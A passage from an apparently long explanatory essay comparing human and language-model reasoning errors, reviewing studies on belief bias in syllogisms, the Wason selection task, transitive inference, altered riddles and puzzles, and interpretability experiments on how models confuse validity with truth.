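Some people who solve a problem without a hint would have solved it anyway. Between 20% and 41% of the students who had memorized the general's story solved the tumour problem before any hint, but about 8% of people solve it without the story. The story alone therefore helped between one student in eight and one in three. By contrast, the practised water-jar solvers and the chess players failed because of their preparation, and most would probably have done well if they had come to the problem fresh. This comparison is harder to make for language models, because their preparation can't be removed so easily.

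People can misjudge even everyday situations when a single word changes. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) asked 142 people to choose the likelier of two endings for short scenarios. Participants were right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Almost everyone knows that soup on the stove gets warmer when Ali turns on the stove, but if the soup is on the table, many people still choose "warmer". Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that some items are debatable, since a stove might warm a nearby table a little. But carelessness does not fully explain the errors, because when a second group of 70 people were shown the questions they had got wrong, they tended to make the same mistakes again and even defend them.

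Most participants in these experiments were undergraduates or schoolchildren who worked for a few minutes, usually with nothing at stake, which probably lowered their scores. The kiwi problem also requires much less than the tumour problem, since the solver only has to ignore a number rather than think of something new. The low rates of spontaneous transfer therefore can't be used to estimate how many adults would subtract the five small kiwis.

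## The same content effects in language models

Comparing a model's score with results from old psychology experiments is risky, because the participants and the model rarely faced the same problems, and the model may have read the published ones during training. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this by writing new problems and giving them to both people and language models, to test whether models show the content effects that psychologists had found in people.

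The paper's first version, in 2022, tested only models. A 2023 version added human participants, and the final version appeared in 2024. The five models were DeepMind's Chinchilla, three versions of Google's PaLM 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. All date from 2022 or 2023 and answered without writing out any reasoning, so their scores are out of date.

### Three tasks and one measure

In the easiest task, people and models completed a comparison such as "If seas are bigger than puddles, then puddles are", choosing between "smaller than seas" and "bigger than seas". In a conflicting version, the premise was that seas are smaller than puddles, so the right answer contradicted common knowledge. A nonsense version used invented words such as "vuffs" and "feps".

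The next task was to judge whether a syllogism was valid. Lampinen and colleagues wrote 12 sets of four arguments. The four arguments in each set used the same three terms, such as reptiles, animals and flowers, and covered every combination of valid or invalid argument and believable or unbelievable conclusion. The words were therefore roughly the same in every condition.

The hardest task was the Wason selection task, which used 12 realistic rules, 12 arbitrary rules and 12 nonsense rules. One realistic rule was that passengers travelling outside the United States must have shown a passport. One arbitrary rule was that cards with a plural word have a positive emotion. One nonsense rule was that cards with more "bem" have less "stope".

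The content effect was the difference in a solver's accuracy between problems whose content supported the right answer and problems whose content conflicted with it. A solver who gets 90% of the supportive problems right and 60% of the conflicting ones has a content effect of 30 points, while a purely algebraic reasoner would have none. Nothing in the selection task contradicts the solver's beliefs, so the effect there was the difference in accuracy between realistic and arbitrary rules.

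The human participants were native English speakers in the UK, recruited online. At first 625 people took part, each answering one question from each task. They did so badly on the selection task that the researchers recruited another 360 and offered them 50 pence for getting it right, which made no significant difference. For the models, the researchers calculated how much each question raised the probability of each permitted answer, and took the answer that gained most as the model's choice. (For the comparisons they simply took the likeliest answer.)

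### What people and models got right

On the comparisons, people and models were right most of the time, and neither showed a significant content effect. On the syllogisms, people and all five models showed one. They tended to call an argument valid if its conclusion was believable, whether or not the conclusion followed. They were more likely to call an argument invalid if its conclusion was unbelievable, but most of their answers then depended more on the logic, much as the Plymouth students' answers had in 1983. Chinchilla and the medium-sized PaLM 2 were exceptions, and answered mostly by believability whether the conclusion was believable or not.

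In the selection task, participants had to pick exactly two of four cards, so a guesser would be right one time in six. People as a whole did not do significantly better than that, though they did better on realistic rules than on arbitrary ones. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance on the realistic rules but stayed close to it on the others.

All five models also did better on realistic rules, though in two of them the advantage was only marginally significant. The models were generally more accurate than people and showed larger content effects. Two of the larger models beat chance even on arbitrary rules.

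This isn't good evidence that the models of 2023 reasoned better than people. Most participants finished the study in under ten minutes, and the format may have worked against them, since many people given the classic puzzle want to turn over only one card. Their score also depends on which participants are included. If the slowest 15% are the right comparison, people do better on realistic rules.

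Lampinen and colleagues found a further parallel in the models' confidence, which they measured as the gap between the probabilities of a model's top two answers. Models tended to be more confident when they were right and less confident when the conclusion contradicted common knowledge. On comparisons and syllogisms, they were also more confident about problems people answered quickly, even after the researchers controlled for the type of problem and whether the answer was right. The researchers found no such link on the selection task.

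### Where the errors differed

People and models got the selection task wrong in different ways. People often chose the two cards that the rule mentions, the equivalents of D and 3. They also chose two cards from the same half of the rule, such as D and K, surprisingly often. Models made both mistakes less often than people, but they more often chose a number card together with the equivalent of the K, which the rule does not mention.

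This difference could mean that models arrive at their answers differently, but it is not very well established. The models' errors changed with the scoring method, and in some cases a simpler method made them look more like people's. People could also click on one card at a time and change their minds before continuing, whereas a model had to produce both cards at once. Human errors also vary, and the Warwick mathematicians made different mistakes from the historians.

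### Belief bias in newer models

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. The models, the latest from 2025, included Google's Gemini 2.5 and several small versions of Meta's Llama. Twelve were more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted, by 0.8 to 46.9 points, and the other two were more accurate when they conflicted. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 points.

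The four most accurate models were right at least 99% of the time, and their gaps were below two points. So by 2025 the best models had almost no belief bias on problems of this kind.

The large gaps are harder to interpret, because Poddar and colleagues counted every argument made of nonsense words as having an unbelievable conclusion. Their totals imply that 64 of the 82 arguments on which logic and belief "agreed" were invalid, while 58 of the 78 on which they "conflicted" were valid. A model that rejected every argument would therefore score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, and would appear to have a belief bias of 52 points even though content had no effect on its answers. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest gap, came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. The two models with reversed gaps tended to accept too many arguments. The average gap of 11 points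 therefore mixes belief bias with a general tendency to accept or reject arguments.

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, avoided this problem by comparing valid arguments only with other valid ones, and invalid arguments only with other invalid ones, then averaging the two gaps. A solver who always says yes scores zero on this measure. They wrote 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 possible combinations of premises and tested ten models on them. Each model answered once directly and once after being told to reason step by step, a method known as chain of thought.

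The table gives the percentage of correct answers for two of these models. The last column gives the percentage for the 120 Plymouth students combined, calculated with the same formula. The comparison is rough because the students judged different arguments, all built on one pair of premise forms.

| Type of argument | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, step by step | Plymouth students |
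|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 100 | 99 | 97 | 95 | 89 |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 61 | 93 | 61 | 93 | 56 |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 68 | 87 | 91 | 99 | 29 |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 98 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 90 |
| Content effect (points) | 35 | 10 | 21 | 1 | 47 |

Both models had a clear content effect when they answered directly, though smaller than the students', and reasoning step by step removed most of it. Solvers with similar overall effects can still fail on different problems, as the models and the students did here. The students' main weakness was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions. Qwen3-14B rejected nine in ten of those, and its main weakness was rejecting valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

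Models' reasoning about rules of behaviour is another reason for caution. Psychologists generally think that people reason more easily about what someone must or may do than about what is certain or possible, partly because people do well on the drinking-age puzzle. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested models on both kinds of reasoning, using statements that agreed with common sense, contradicted it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children") or made no sense. Content affected the models' answers in both kinds, but the models did not reliably find obligation easier, and the result depended on the task. Even the best models were often inconsistent on basic steps, such as inferring that something obligatory is also permitted. Ozeki and colleagues relied on earlier psychological findings for the comparison with people and did not test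 people on these items.

### Why thinking longer helps on some problems

Psychologists have often explained belief bias by saying that people have a fast, intuitive way of answering and a slow, deliberate one that can correct it. They have found, for example, that a time limit increases belief bias. Some AI researchers concluded from this that a neural network supplies only the fast part and needs a separate symbolic system for the slow part. Lampinen and colleagues disagreed because a single network had answered some problems logically and others by content. After a few worked examples, Chinchilla's answers on the comparisons went from strongly biased to nearly perfect.

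Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied how one solver can work in both ways. They used transitive inference, in which you learn that A ranks above B and B above C, and conclude that A ranks above C. Most people know at once that windmills are larger than toasters, though they have probably never compared the two. But if all you know about four strangers is that Max is taller than Owen, Leo is taller than Max, and Owen is taller than Zoe, you have to go through the statements one by one to find out whether Leo is taller than Zoe.

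Items that are far apart in an order are easier to compare if you rely on already knowing that order, since the sizes of an elephant and a mouse are harder to confuse than those of a horse and a cow. But distance makes the comparison harder if you have to work through a chain of statements, because the chain is longer and each step can introduce an error.

Russin and colleagues gave 99 people eight statements about the weights of nine animals, such as "The horse is heavier than the dog", in scrambled order, and asked which of two animals was heavier based on the statements. The statements were true for 49 participants, while the other 50 saw statements based on a shuffled weight order, in which a dog might outweigh a horse. The second group made more mistakes, especially when the right answer contradicted the animals' real weights. When the two animals were further apart in the weight order,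 people who saw true statements did better, while those who saw shuffled ones did worse and took longer. So people seem to have relied on what they already knew when it agreed with the statements, and to have worked through the statements when it did not.

The researchers recruited 132 people and dropped 33, of whom 18 had answered no better than chance. Excluding those 18 makes sense for studying how people solve the problem, but the remaining scores would be too high for a human baseline.

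The researchers then tested 22 open-weight models on five real orderings, such as countries by population, and told the models to use only the statements given. When the models answered directly, they were more accurate with true statements than with reversed ones in 81 of the 110 combinations of model and ordering. Reasoning first improved their accuracy on the reversed statements in 98 of the 110. The further apart two items were in an ordering, the more reasoning the models generally needed.

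Reasoning is less helpful on other kinds of problem. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested seven models from four families on 30 short management scenarios covering six biases in human judgement. These included anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself, and framing, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses. Each scenario had a neutral version and one designed to trigger the bias, and Kraishan measured how much a model's answer changed between them. In all four families, the answers changed slightly more with reasoning than without, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

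Only anchoring affected the models as it affects people. Framing reliably moved the models' answers in the opposite direction from people's, and three other biases also had reversed effects in every model, though not reliably across scenarios. Kraishan tested no human participants and used only five scenarios for each bias.

These findings are less contradictory than they look. A syllogism or a list of weights has a procedure that, carried out correctly, leads to the answer whatever the solver believes. Estimation has no such procedure, so someone who has seen an irrelevant number can think at length and still start from it. Kraishan found a hint of this when he told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell slightly in all five scenarios, though the change was just short of statistical significance.

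The studies also measured different things. Kraishan counted movement in either direction as bias, whereas studies of belief bias count only mistakes in the direction of belief. Some of his reversals may not be faults. In the loss aversion scenarios, for instance, he suggests that the models may have chosen as a person calculating the average payoff would.

Not all the models in his study reasoned for long. GPT-5.1 wrote about 117 tokens of reasoning regardless of the limit he set, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged at most 620. Short reasoning may also explain why Poddar and colleagues saw no benefit from asking models to think step by step. They asked for a one-word answer at the same time, which may have left some models little room to reason.

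### Copied mistakes or useful expectations

Lampinen and colleagues proposed two explanations for content effects in language models. The first is that people make mistakes when they reason about strange or false premises, some of those mistakes end up in text, and a model trained to predict the text learns to make them too. The second is that content effects are a by-product of a useful habit. Most text describes believable situations, so a model that expects believable conclusions will usually predict the next words correctly. Human reasoners may similarly develop this habit because they mostly meet familiar situations in which believable conclusions are true. Both explanations could be true, and the experiments could not distinguish between them.

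Russin and colleagues have better evidence on this question, because they also trained small neural networks from scratch on artificial orderings. These networks were never trained on human writing, so they could not have copied human mistakes. One ordering appeared in a fifth of the training examples, which gave the networks something like common knowledge. When the researchers showed them the reverse of that ordering and had them answer directly, the networks mostly followed the familiar order and did worse than chance on all but neighbouring items. They recovered when they could work through the statements step by step.

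A content effect can arise in a learner that has only seen some facts more often than others. This doesn't prove that large language models got theirs this way, since they may also have copied human mistakes. Another experiment with the small networks suggests that the training examples affect the balance between memorizing orderings and reading the statements. When a few orderings dominated the examples, the networks memorized them and did badly with new ones. When many different orderings appeared equally often, the networks learned to read the statements but did not remember particular orderings well. Networks trained between these extremes both memorized orderings and learned to read the statements.

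Bertolazzi and colleagues suggest a similar reason for belief bias. Most valid arguments that people write also have true premises, so a model rarely sees a valid argument with a false conclusion and may never learn to separate validity from truth. The paper did not test this against training data. If the explanation is right, more practice with valid arguments from false premises should reduce the bias. People's belief bias shrinks with practice and feedback, which is some evidence for this.

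Kraishan's results are hard to explain by copying alone, because a model that had only absorbed human mistakes should respond to framing as people do. He speculates that later training, in which developers reward the answers people prefer, reversed the human framing effect rather than just removing it.

### Validity and truth inside a model

Bertolazzi and colleagues also looked for the effect inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents what it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model judged a syllogism. They averaged the activations separately for arguments the model called valid and those it called invalid, then subtracted one average from the other to get a direction along which the two groups differ. They found a second direction in the same way for simple statements that the model called true or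 false.

To check that these directions affected the model's judgements, they added or subtracted them while the model was working. Doing this in the later layers reversed nearly all of its judgements. They then compared the two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In two of the models, the similarity between "valid" and "true" was about 0.5 to 0.6. It was slightly negative between "valid" and "harmless", and about 0.1 between "valid" and a distinction between broader and narrower terms.

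Because of this overlap, adding the direction for "true" could make a model call an invalid argument valid, and adding the direction for "valid" could make it call a false statement true. Across the ten models and several wordings of the instructions, the content effect was larger when the two directions were more similar. Adding a direction meant to separate the two tasks reduced Qwen2.5-32B's content effect from 35 points to 7 and slightly raised its accuracy. In these models, at least, confusing truth with validity appears to be part of the mechanism of belief bias.

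The similarity between the two directions does not fully explain the content effect. When the models reasoned step by step, the effect shrank, but the directions remained about as similar as before. Bertolazzi and colleagues leave the reason open. They examined only the moment before the final judgement, so the models may have worked out the right answer from the premises earlier in their reasoning.

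Russin and colleagues tested that possibility more directly on orderings. In the model Qwen3-32B, they erased the direction that encodes an item's place in a familiar ordering. The model became worse at answering from memory but could still reason from statements in the prompt. They then disabled the 32 of its 4,096 attention heads that looked up the relevant statements while it reasoned. This impaired its reasoning but hardly changed its memory. The model therefore uses largely separate parts for recall and for reasoning from the prompt. A model that answers directly relies mostly on recall, even if it could reach the right answer by reasoning from the prompt.

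### What similar errors can show

The small networks had only four layers and had learned nothing but artificial orderings, yet they showed a content effect resembling human belief bias. Any solver that stores knowledge and also has to reason from stated premises will be prone to this if it does not keep the two fully separate. Content effects in both people and language models are therefore good evidence that they share this problem, but much weaker evidence that they solve it in the same way.

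Detailed similarities between models and people are stronger evidence than broad ones. Models are less confident on the problems that take people longer, which didn't have to be the case. But there could be a simpler explanation, such as awkward wording or rare words that slow people down and also make models less certain. The differences matter too. Models and people made different mistakes with the cards, the Qwen models and the Plymouth students failed on different kinds of syllogism, and framing shifted Kraishan's models in the wrong direction.

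Russin and colleagues also point out parallels with the brain. Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex couldn't put names in order from scrambled statements, which resembles what happened when the researchers disabled the attention heads. In another study, with only 11 people in each group, those who took a drug that blocks explicit memory did better afterwards on some untrained comparisons, as did networks whose heads were disabled during training. At most, these parallels suggest that brains and networks both keep memory and step-by-step reasoning somewhat separate, not that attention heads work like brain tissue.

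This evidence doesn't establish the stronger reply to skeptics, that a model subtracts five small kiwis for the same reason a child might. The kiwi problem involves no conflict between logic and belief, and nobody has traced the two mistakes to a common source.

By 2025 the best models showed hardly any belief bias, so there was little for critics of AI to cite as a failure or for defenders to excuse as a human one. This success may not extend to unfamiliar reasoning. Syllogisms have only 64 combinations of premises, and textbooks list which ones yield a valid conclusion, so a model could have learned them all.

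## Altered problems given to people and models side by side

Altered problems are a harder test than syllogisms of whether a model is reasoning, provided that people take the same test. A model may have learned from textbooks which syllogisms are valid, but no textbook contains the answer to a newly rewritten riddle. Two studies from 2026 gave people and models the same questions and reached opposite conclusions. In one, people did badly on the original riddles and well on altered versions, while models did the reverse. In the other, people and most models made mistakes on the same everyday situations.

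### Riddles without the trick

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because his horse is called Friday. If he leaves on Monday instead, the riddle no longer needs a trick answer, because Monday is three days after Friday. *The Riddle Riddle*, a paper by Princeton researchers, makes this kind of change to 30 riddles from the internet. In one original, three girls sharing an umbrella stay dry because it isn't raining. In the altered version it is raining, but each girl has her own umbrella. In another original, six people each take an egg from a basket of six, and one egg is still in the basket because the last person took the basket with the egg inside. In the altered version only five people take an egg, so one is left.

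The researchers put each of the 60 questions to nine models ten times, asking for one definite answer and a one-sentence explanation. Each of the 100 human participants answered three original and three altered riddles. The models got 84.9% of the originals right but 50.7% of the altered ones. People got 50.5% of the originals right and 80.5% of the altered ones. Over both kinds together, the models averaged 67.9% and the people 65.8%, so a single combined score would have shown almost no difference between them.

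The researchers also recorded whether each answer relied on a trick or took the question at face value. People relied on a trick in 63.3% of their answers to the original riddles and 11.6% of their answers to the altered ones, compared with 82.7% and 49.7% for the models. Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick that wasn't there. When people got an original riddle wrong, they had taken the question literally 57.6% of the time and had otherwise tried a trick that didn't work.

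People read the same misleading wording as the models and answered correctly four times out of five. Expecting a trick is sensible, since almost everything that sounds like a riddle has one, and "How is that possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. The researchers considered the argument that the models were making a reasonable statistical guess, but replied that a solver who guesses from the form of a question hasn't checked whether that question needs a trick.

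The scoring probably doesn't explain the result. The researchers had planned to accept only one answer to each riddle, but found that some had other valid solutions, so they also reported a more lenient score, which is the one given here. Under the strict rule, people got 36.7% of the original riddles and 77.4% of the altered ones right, and the models' accuracy still fell sharply on the altered ones. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the models' answers, while two people marked the human ones. A person rechecked 240 of the models' answers and agreed with almost all of Claude's marks.

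### What the models had memorized

To find out whether the models were recalling these riddles, the researchers showed each model the first 40% of every original and asked it to continue word for word, which a solver who had never seen the riddle could not do. All nine models completed a well-known riddle about an echo almost exactly, but there were others that no model could complete.

The table compares this memory test with the scores. All figures are percentages.

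| Solver | Riddles completed almost word for word | Originals solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 | 96.0 | 86.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43 | 97.7 | 34.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 94.3 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 86.0 | 43.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30 | 78.0 | 39.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27 | 89.3 | 46.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10 | 74.8 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 73.4 | 50.4 |
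| Qwen3.5 397B | 3 | 73.5 | 50.7 |
| 100 people | not tested | 50.5 | 80.5 |

Models that could reproduce more of the riddles also solved more of the originals. For individual riddles, the researchers found that a model's memory of a riddle helped it with the original and hurt it on the altered version. If a model would otherwise have a 50% chance of solving either version, remembering the riddle one standard deviation better raised its chance to about 59% on the original and lowered it to about 43% on the altered version.

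Memory can't be the whole explanation, however. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the same number of riddles, but Opus scored worst on the altered versions and Gemini scored best. The researchers estimate that Opus looked for a trick in 78% of the altered riddles and Gemini in 3%. Gemini also beat the human participants on both the original and altered versions. A language model can therefore have memorized the famous riddles and still answer altered versions well, although the study doesn't show what made Gemini different.

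The researchers report that none of the models used extended reasoning, although reasoning models normally do. They turned it off for Qwen3.5 because its answers kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. The human participants had no time limit. Step-by-step reasoning might have prevented many of the models' mistakes, since it removed most of the belief bias from some models' answers to syllogisms. The scores therefore describe models that answer more or less immediately, and people no longer use the strongest models this way on hard problems.

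### Soup, stew and coffee

Studdiford and Lupyan suspected that people's everyday reasoning depends on familiar patterns as much as a model's does. They wrote 433 short questions about ordinary events, such as objects moving, liquids heating up and people turning around. Each of the 142 participants answered 55 of them online.

People averaged 71%, but their accuracy varied widely by type of question. When an action had its usual effect, as when somebody pours water into a cup and the cup gets wet, people were right 92% of the time. When the action should have changed nothing, they were right 79% of the time. If a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, the painting is still north of Ali, but people got compass questions like this right only 58% of the time. They did slightly better, at 64%, when a distant city or landmark replaced the painting.

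The form of the question also affected people's answers. Many people wrongly said that soup left on the table gets warmer, but when they read that the soup got colder, most correctly inferred that it had been on the table. They evidently knew how stoves affect soup but didn't always use that knowledge.

In a follow-up test, Studdiford and Lupyan changed only the object. When Ali turned on the stove with coffee on the table, 79% of people said the coffee gets colder. Fewer than 1% said this about stew on the table. People may have taken the mention of the stove as a hint that Ali was heating the stew, as a listener would in conversation. That would make the mistake similar to the Moses illusion.

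The researchers retested a second group to check for carelessness. Missing a question the first time raised the odds of missing it again almost fourfold, and people's scores in the two rounds were moderately correlated (0.60). The paper reports the group's size inconsistently, as 70 in one place and 49 in another. If people saw only their missed questions again, it is also unclear what the fourfold increase is measured against.

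The stew question is better evidence against carelessness. Inattentive people who picked at random would have been right about half the time, but less than 1% of answers were right, so nearly everyone must have had a shared reason for choosing "warmer".

Another worry is that some online participants used chatbots, which would make people's answers look more like the models' answers. Studdiford and Lupyan collected the answers in January 2025, before AI agents that can complete online surveys were common. They also looked for a separate cluster of participants with unusually model-like answers and found none.

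### Models that resemble people and models that beat them

The researchers gave the same questions to 46 language models, ranging from GPT-2 XL to GPT-5.2. The model whose errors best matched people's was Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model. When the researchers grouped the questions by topic and form, the groups that were hard for people also tended to be hard for Gemma (correlation 0.89). Gemma was right only 61% of the time, though, while a larger version did about as well as people.

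DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average. They resembled people less because they avoided mistakes that people often made. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote more reasoning on the questions that people got wrong more often, so the same questions may have been harder for it even though it usually solved them.

These results support the reply that people fail too, but give less support to the idea that AI errors generally resemble human errors. The resemblance was strongest in a model that did worse than people and weaker in models that did better.

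### Which parts of a model produce human-like errors

A model might match people because it has learned an abstract rule imperfectly, or because it responds to particular things such as stews and paintings. Studdiford and Lupyan examined the models' attention heads to distinguish these possibilities.

1. For each question, they wrote three versions with a change that affects the answer, such as putting the painting south of Ali instead of north. They wrote three more with a change that should not matter, such as replacing the painting with a mountain.
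2. They estimated how much the model's preference for the right answer would shift if one head behaved as it did on a changed version while the rest of the model processed the original.
3. They called a head content-sensitive if the irrelevant changes had more effect through it, and abstraction-sensitive if the relevant changes did.
4. They switched off more and more heads of each kind and measured how closely the model's answers still followed people's.

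Switching off even a few content-sensitive attention heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off heads at random. The same was true on average across the 15 models that best matched people. Studdiford and Lupyan concluded that these models resemble people because they match patterns.

This is good evidence that content-sensitive heads contribute to the resemblance, but how much they contribute is uncertain. Switching them off reduced the models' accuracy more than switching off the random heads used for comparison, and a badly damaged model would stop resembling people whatever the heads normally do. Content-sensitive heads also tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can disrupt everything that follows, while the random heads came from throughout the model. Comparing heads from the same layers would help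 rule out an effect of layer position.

The experiment also can't show that people's errors come from a similar mechanism, because nobody can switch off the corresponding parts of a person. The researchers couldn't look inside the proprietary models that did better than people. They don't deny that people have abstract models of the world, and they note that someone who gets the painting question wrong can usually step back and see the mistake.

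### When researchers only assumed that people would succeed

Several other papers use altered puzzles to show that language models rely on memory. Their results for models agree with the riddle study's, but they provide little evidence about people.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing as little text as they could. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the question is whether all of them could ever be the same colour. They could not, but if there are 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, each purple one can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes to this version, but with a long algebraic argument adapted from the proof for the harder original.

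All ten models did worse on the trivial puzzles. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5%, and the reasoning model o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. The researchers then disguised 64 of the trivial puzzles by changing the story but keeping the logic. For example, chameleons became football fans who switch teams. Every model they tried did better on the disguised puzzles than on the undisguised ones, with GPT-4o rising from 33% to 52%.

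This is strong evidence that the familiar wording caused some of the errors, since the logic was the same. However, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the first drafts of the disguised versions, which might have made the wording easier for models. The drop also depends on which puzzles are included. On these 64 puzzles, o3 did slightly better on the trivial versions (75%) than on the originals (73%).

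In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles, giving each variant a new answer. The best of their eleven models, o3, solved 59.7% of the variants, and GPT-4o solved 29.5%. The abstract states that the models did much worse than people, but the people in the study only marked answers and did not solve the puzzles.

Some of these variants might well have fooled people too. In a standard puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is three quarters. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the marking scheme gives the probability as zero. Three leading models answered three quarters, one after explicitly reinterpreting the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", treating the odd wording as a mistake. A person who knew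 the puzzle might do the same.

Other answers are harder to excuse in this way. In the original version of a puzzle about choosing the safest room, the lions have not eaten for three years and must be dead. When the researchers changed this to three days, a model still answered that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, changed only the numbers in a question that states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. An early version of GPT-4 was almost always right with one set of numbers and almost always wrong with another, in 60 attempts at each. It could answer simpler questions about the same families, such as how many siblings Alice has.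 Reasoning models, including o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better, but their accuracy still varied a great deal with the numbers.

The method for solving the Alice question stays the same, so it isn't an altered problem in the way the riddles are. Like the renamed GSM-Symbolic questions, it tests the assumption that irrelevant details won't affect a solver who understands the problem. The coffee and stew question shows that such details sometimes do affect people. But nobody has shown that people's answers to the Alice question would vary like GPT-4's when only the numbers change, and it seems unlikely that they would.

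| Study | What the researchers changed | Models tested | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Riddle Riddle* | Removed the trick from 30 riddles | Nine, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 tested |
| Studdiford and Lupyan | Changed a word or an object in everyday scenarios | 46, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1 | 142 tested |
| Malek and colleagues | Made 97 well-known puzzles trivial | Ten, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Assumed to succeed |
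| Mukhopadhyay and colleagues | Wrote 149 variants of 25 puzzles, with new answers | Eleven, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Only marked the answers |
| Nezhurina and colleagues | Changed the numbers in a question about siblings | Several, including GPT-4, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | Assumed to succeed |

### Why the two human comparisons disagree

Both the riddles and the everyday scenarios contradict what a solver has learned to expect. Most adults have spent years around stoves and have read few riddles, so they expect a stove to heat the stew but don't insist on finding a trick in a story about a cowboy. A language model has learned from a lot of text of both kinds and has often memorized the particular riddle. People and models could therefore fail on different questions for similar reasons. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

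The riddle study compared models that had often memorized the original riddles with people who mostly didn't know them. People solved only half of the originals, and the researchers excluded the eight answers for which a participant had seen the riddle before. They applied no such rule to the models. People do get stuck on methods they have learned, as the water-jar and chess experiments showed, and someone who has told the cowboy riddle many times might also say too quickly that the horse is called Friday.

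The riddle study also made hard questions easy for anybody who reads them literally, because it removed the trick. The soup study made an easy question slightly harder by moving the soup from the stove to the table. People therefore had an advantage on the altered items in the riddle study that they did not have in the soup study.

Other differences probably mattered less, but they make the human scores hard to compare. The Princeton participants answered six questions, while the online participants answered 55 and could take little more than a second on each. The riddles required solvers to answer in their own words, but the scenarios offered only two choices, one of which was the tempting mistake.

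Extended reasoning may account for some of the gap between the models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, had the top score on the everyday questions, and reasoning models did better than most others on the trivial puzzles. It is unclear how well the riddle study excluded reasoning, because it ran Gemini 2.5 Pro on default settings, and Malek and colleagues class that model as one that thinks before answering. If it did reason, this didn't help it much, since it solved only 47% of the altered riddles.

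A third comparison suggests that the kind of problem matters a great deal. *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (Wang, Insulla and Montanari, 2026) gave 270 small puzzles, such as mazes and sudoku grids, to 521 people and to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each puzzle had three to eight correct solutions and was easy enough for both people and models to solve reliably. The researchers studied which correct solution each solver chose.

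The time people took and the amount of reasoning the models wrote were used to estimate how hard each puzzle was. Among puzzles of one kind, people and models largely agreed on which were harder, with average correlations of 0.59 to 0.72. Across all kinds, the correlation was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32. Arithmetic puzzles took people the longest, but the models wrote the least reasoning for them and the most for mazes. Whether a study finds that people and models agree about difficulty can therefore depend on whether it compares problems of one kind or of different kinds.

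People and models also reacted to different changes. Highlighting some squares or mirroring the board affected the models' choices more than people's, although the correct solutions stayed the same. People's choices depended more on the puzzle they had just solved, which is a mild form of the fixation psychologists have found in people. People also chose a wider range of solutions than any of the models. Wang and colleagues counted only correct answers, so their results show that people and models approach these puzzles differently, but they don't show which would fail more often on an altered problem.

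### An experiment that could decide between them

The most useful test would give people the knowledge the models already have. Researchers could teach half of the participants the 30 original riddles and their answers, mixed with other material so the purpose wasn't obvious, and test everyone a few days later. The test would also need newly written riddles that no model could complete from the opening words, each with an altered version. People and models would answer in their own words, and the same judges would mark all the answers without knowing who gave them. The models would answer once with extended reasoning and once without.

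If people who had learned the riddles began giving remembered answers, such as a horse called Friday, to altered versions where they didn't fit, and the models did badly only on famous riddles, the difference between people and models would mostly be in what they had memorized. That would fit Studdiford and Lupyan's view that both rely heavily on familiar patterns. If instead the taught participants still solved about 80% of the altered riddles while the models stayed near 50% even with extended reasoning, the Princeton researchers would have a much stronger case, because it would mean that people check whether a remembered answer fits the question and most models don't. If extended reasoning brought the models up to the human score, the original gap would reflect quick answering more than a lasting difference in ability.

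The result for the taught participants would be easier to interpret if their scores fell. A few days of study is a much weaker influence than a model's training, so participants who still answered well might only have learned the riddles less thoroughly than a model does.

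## Whether a failure shows a missing ability or a limit on using it

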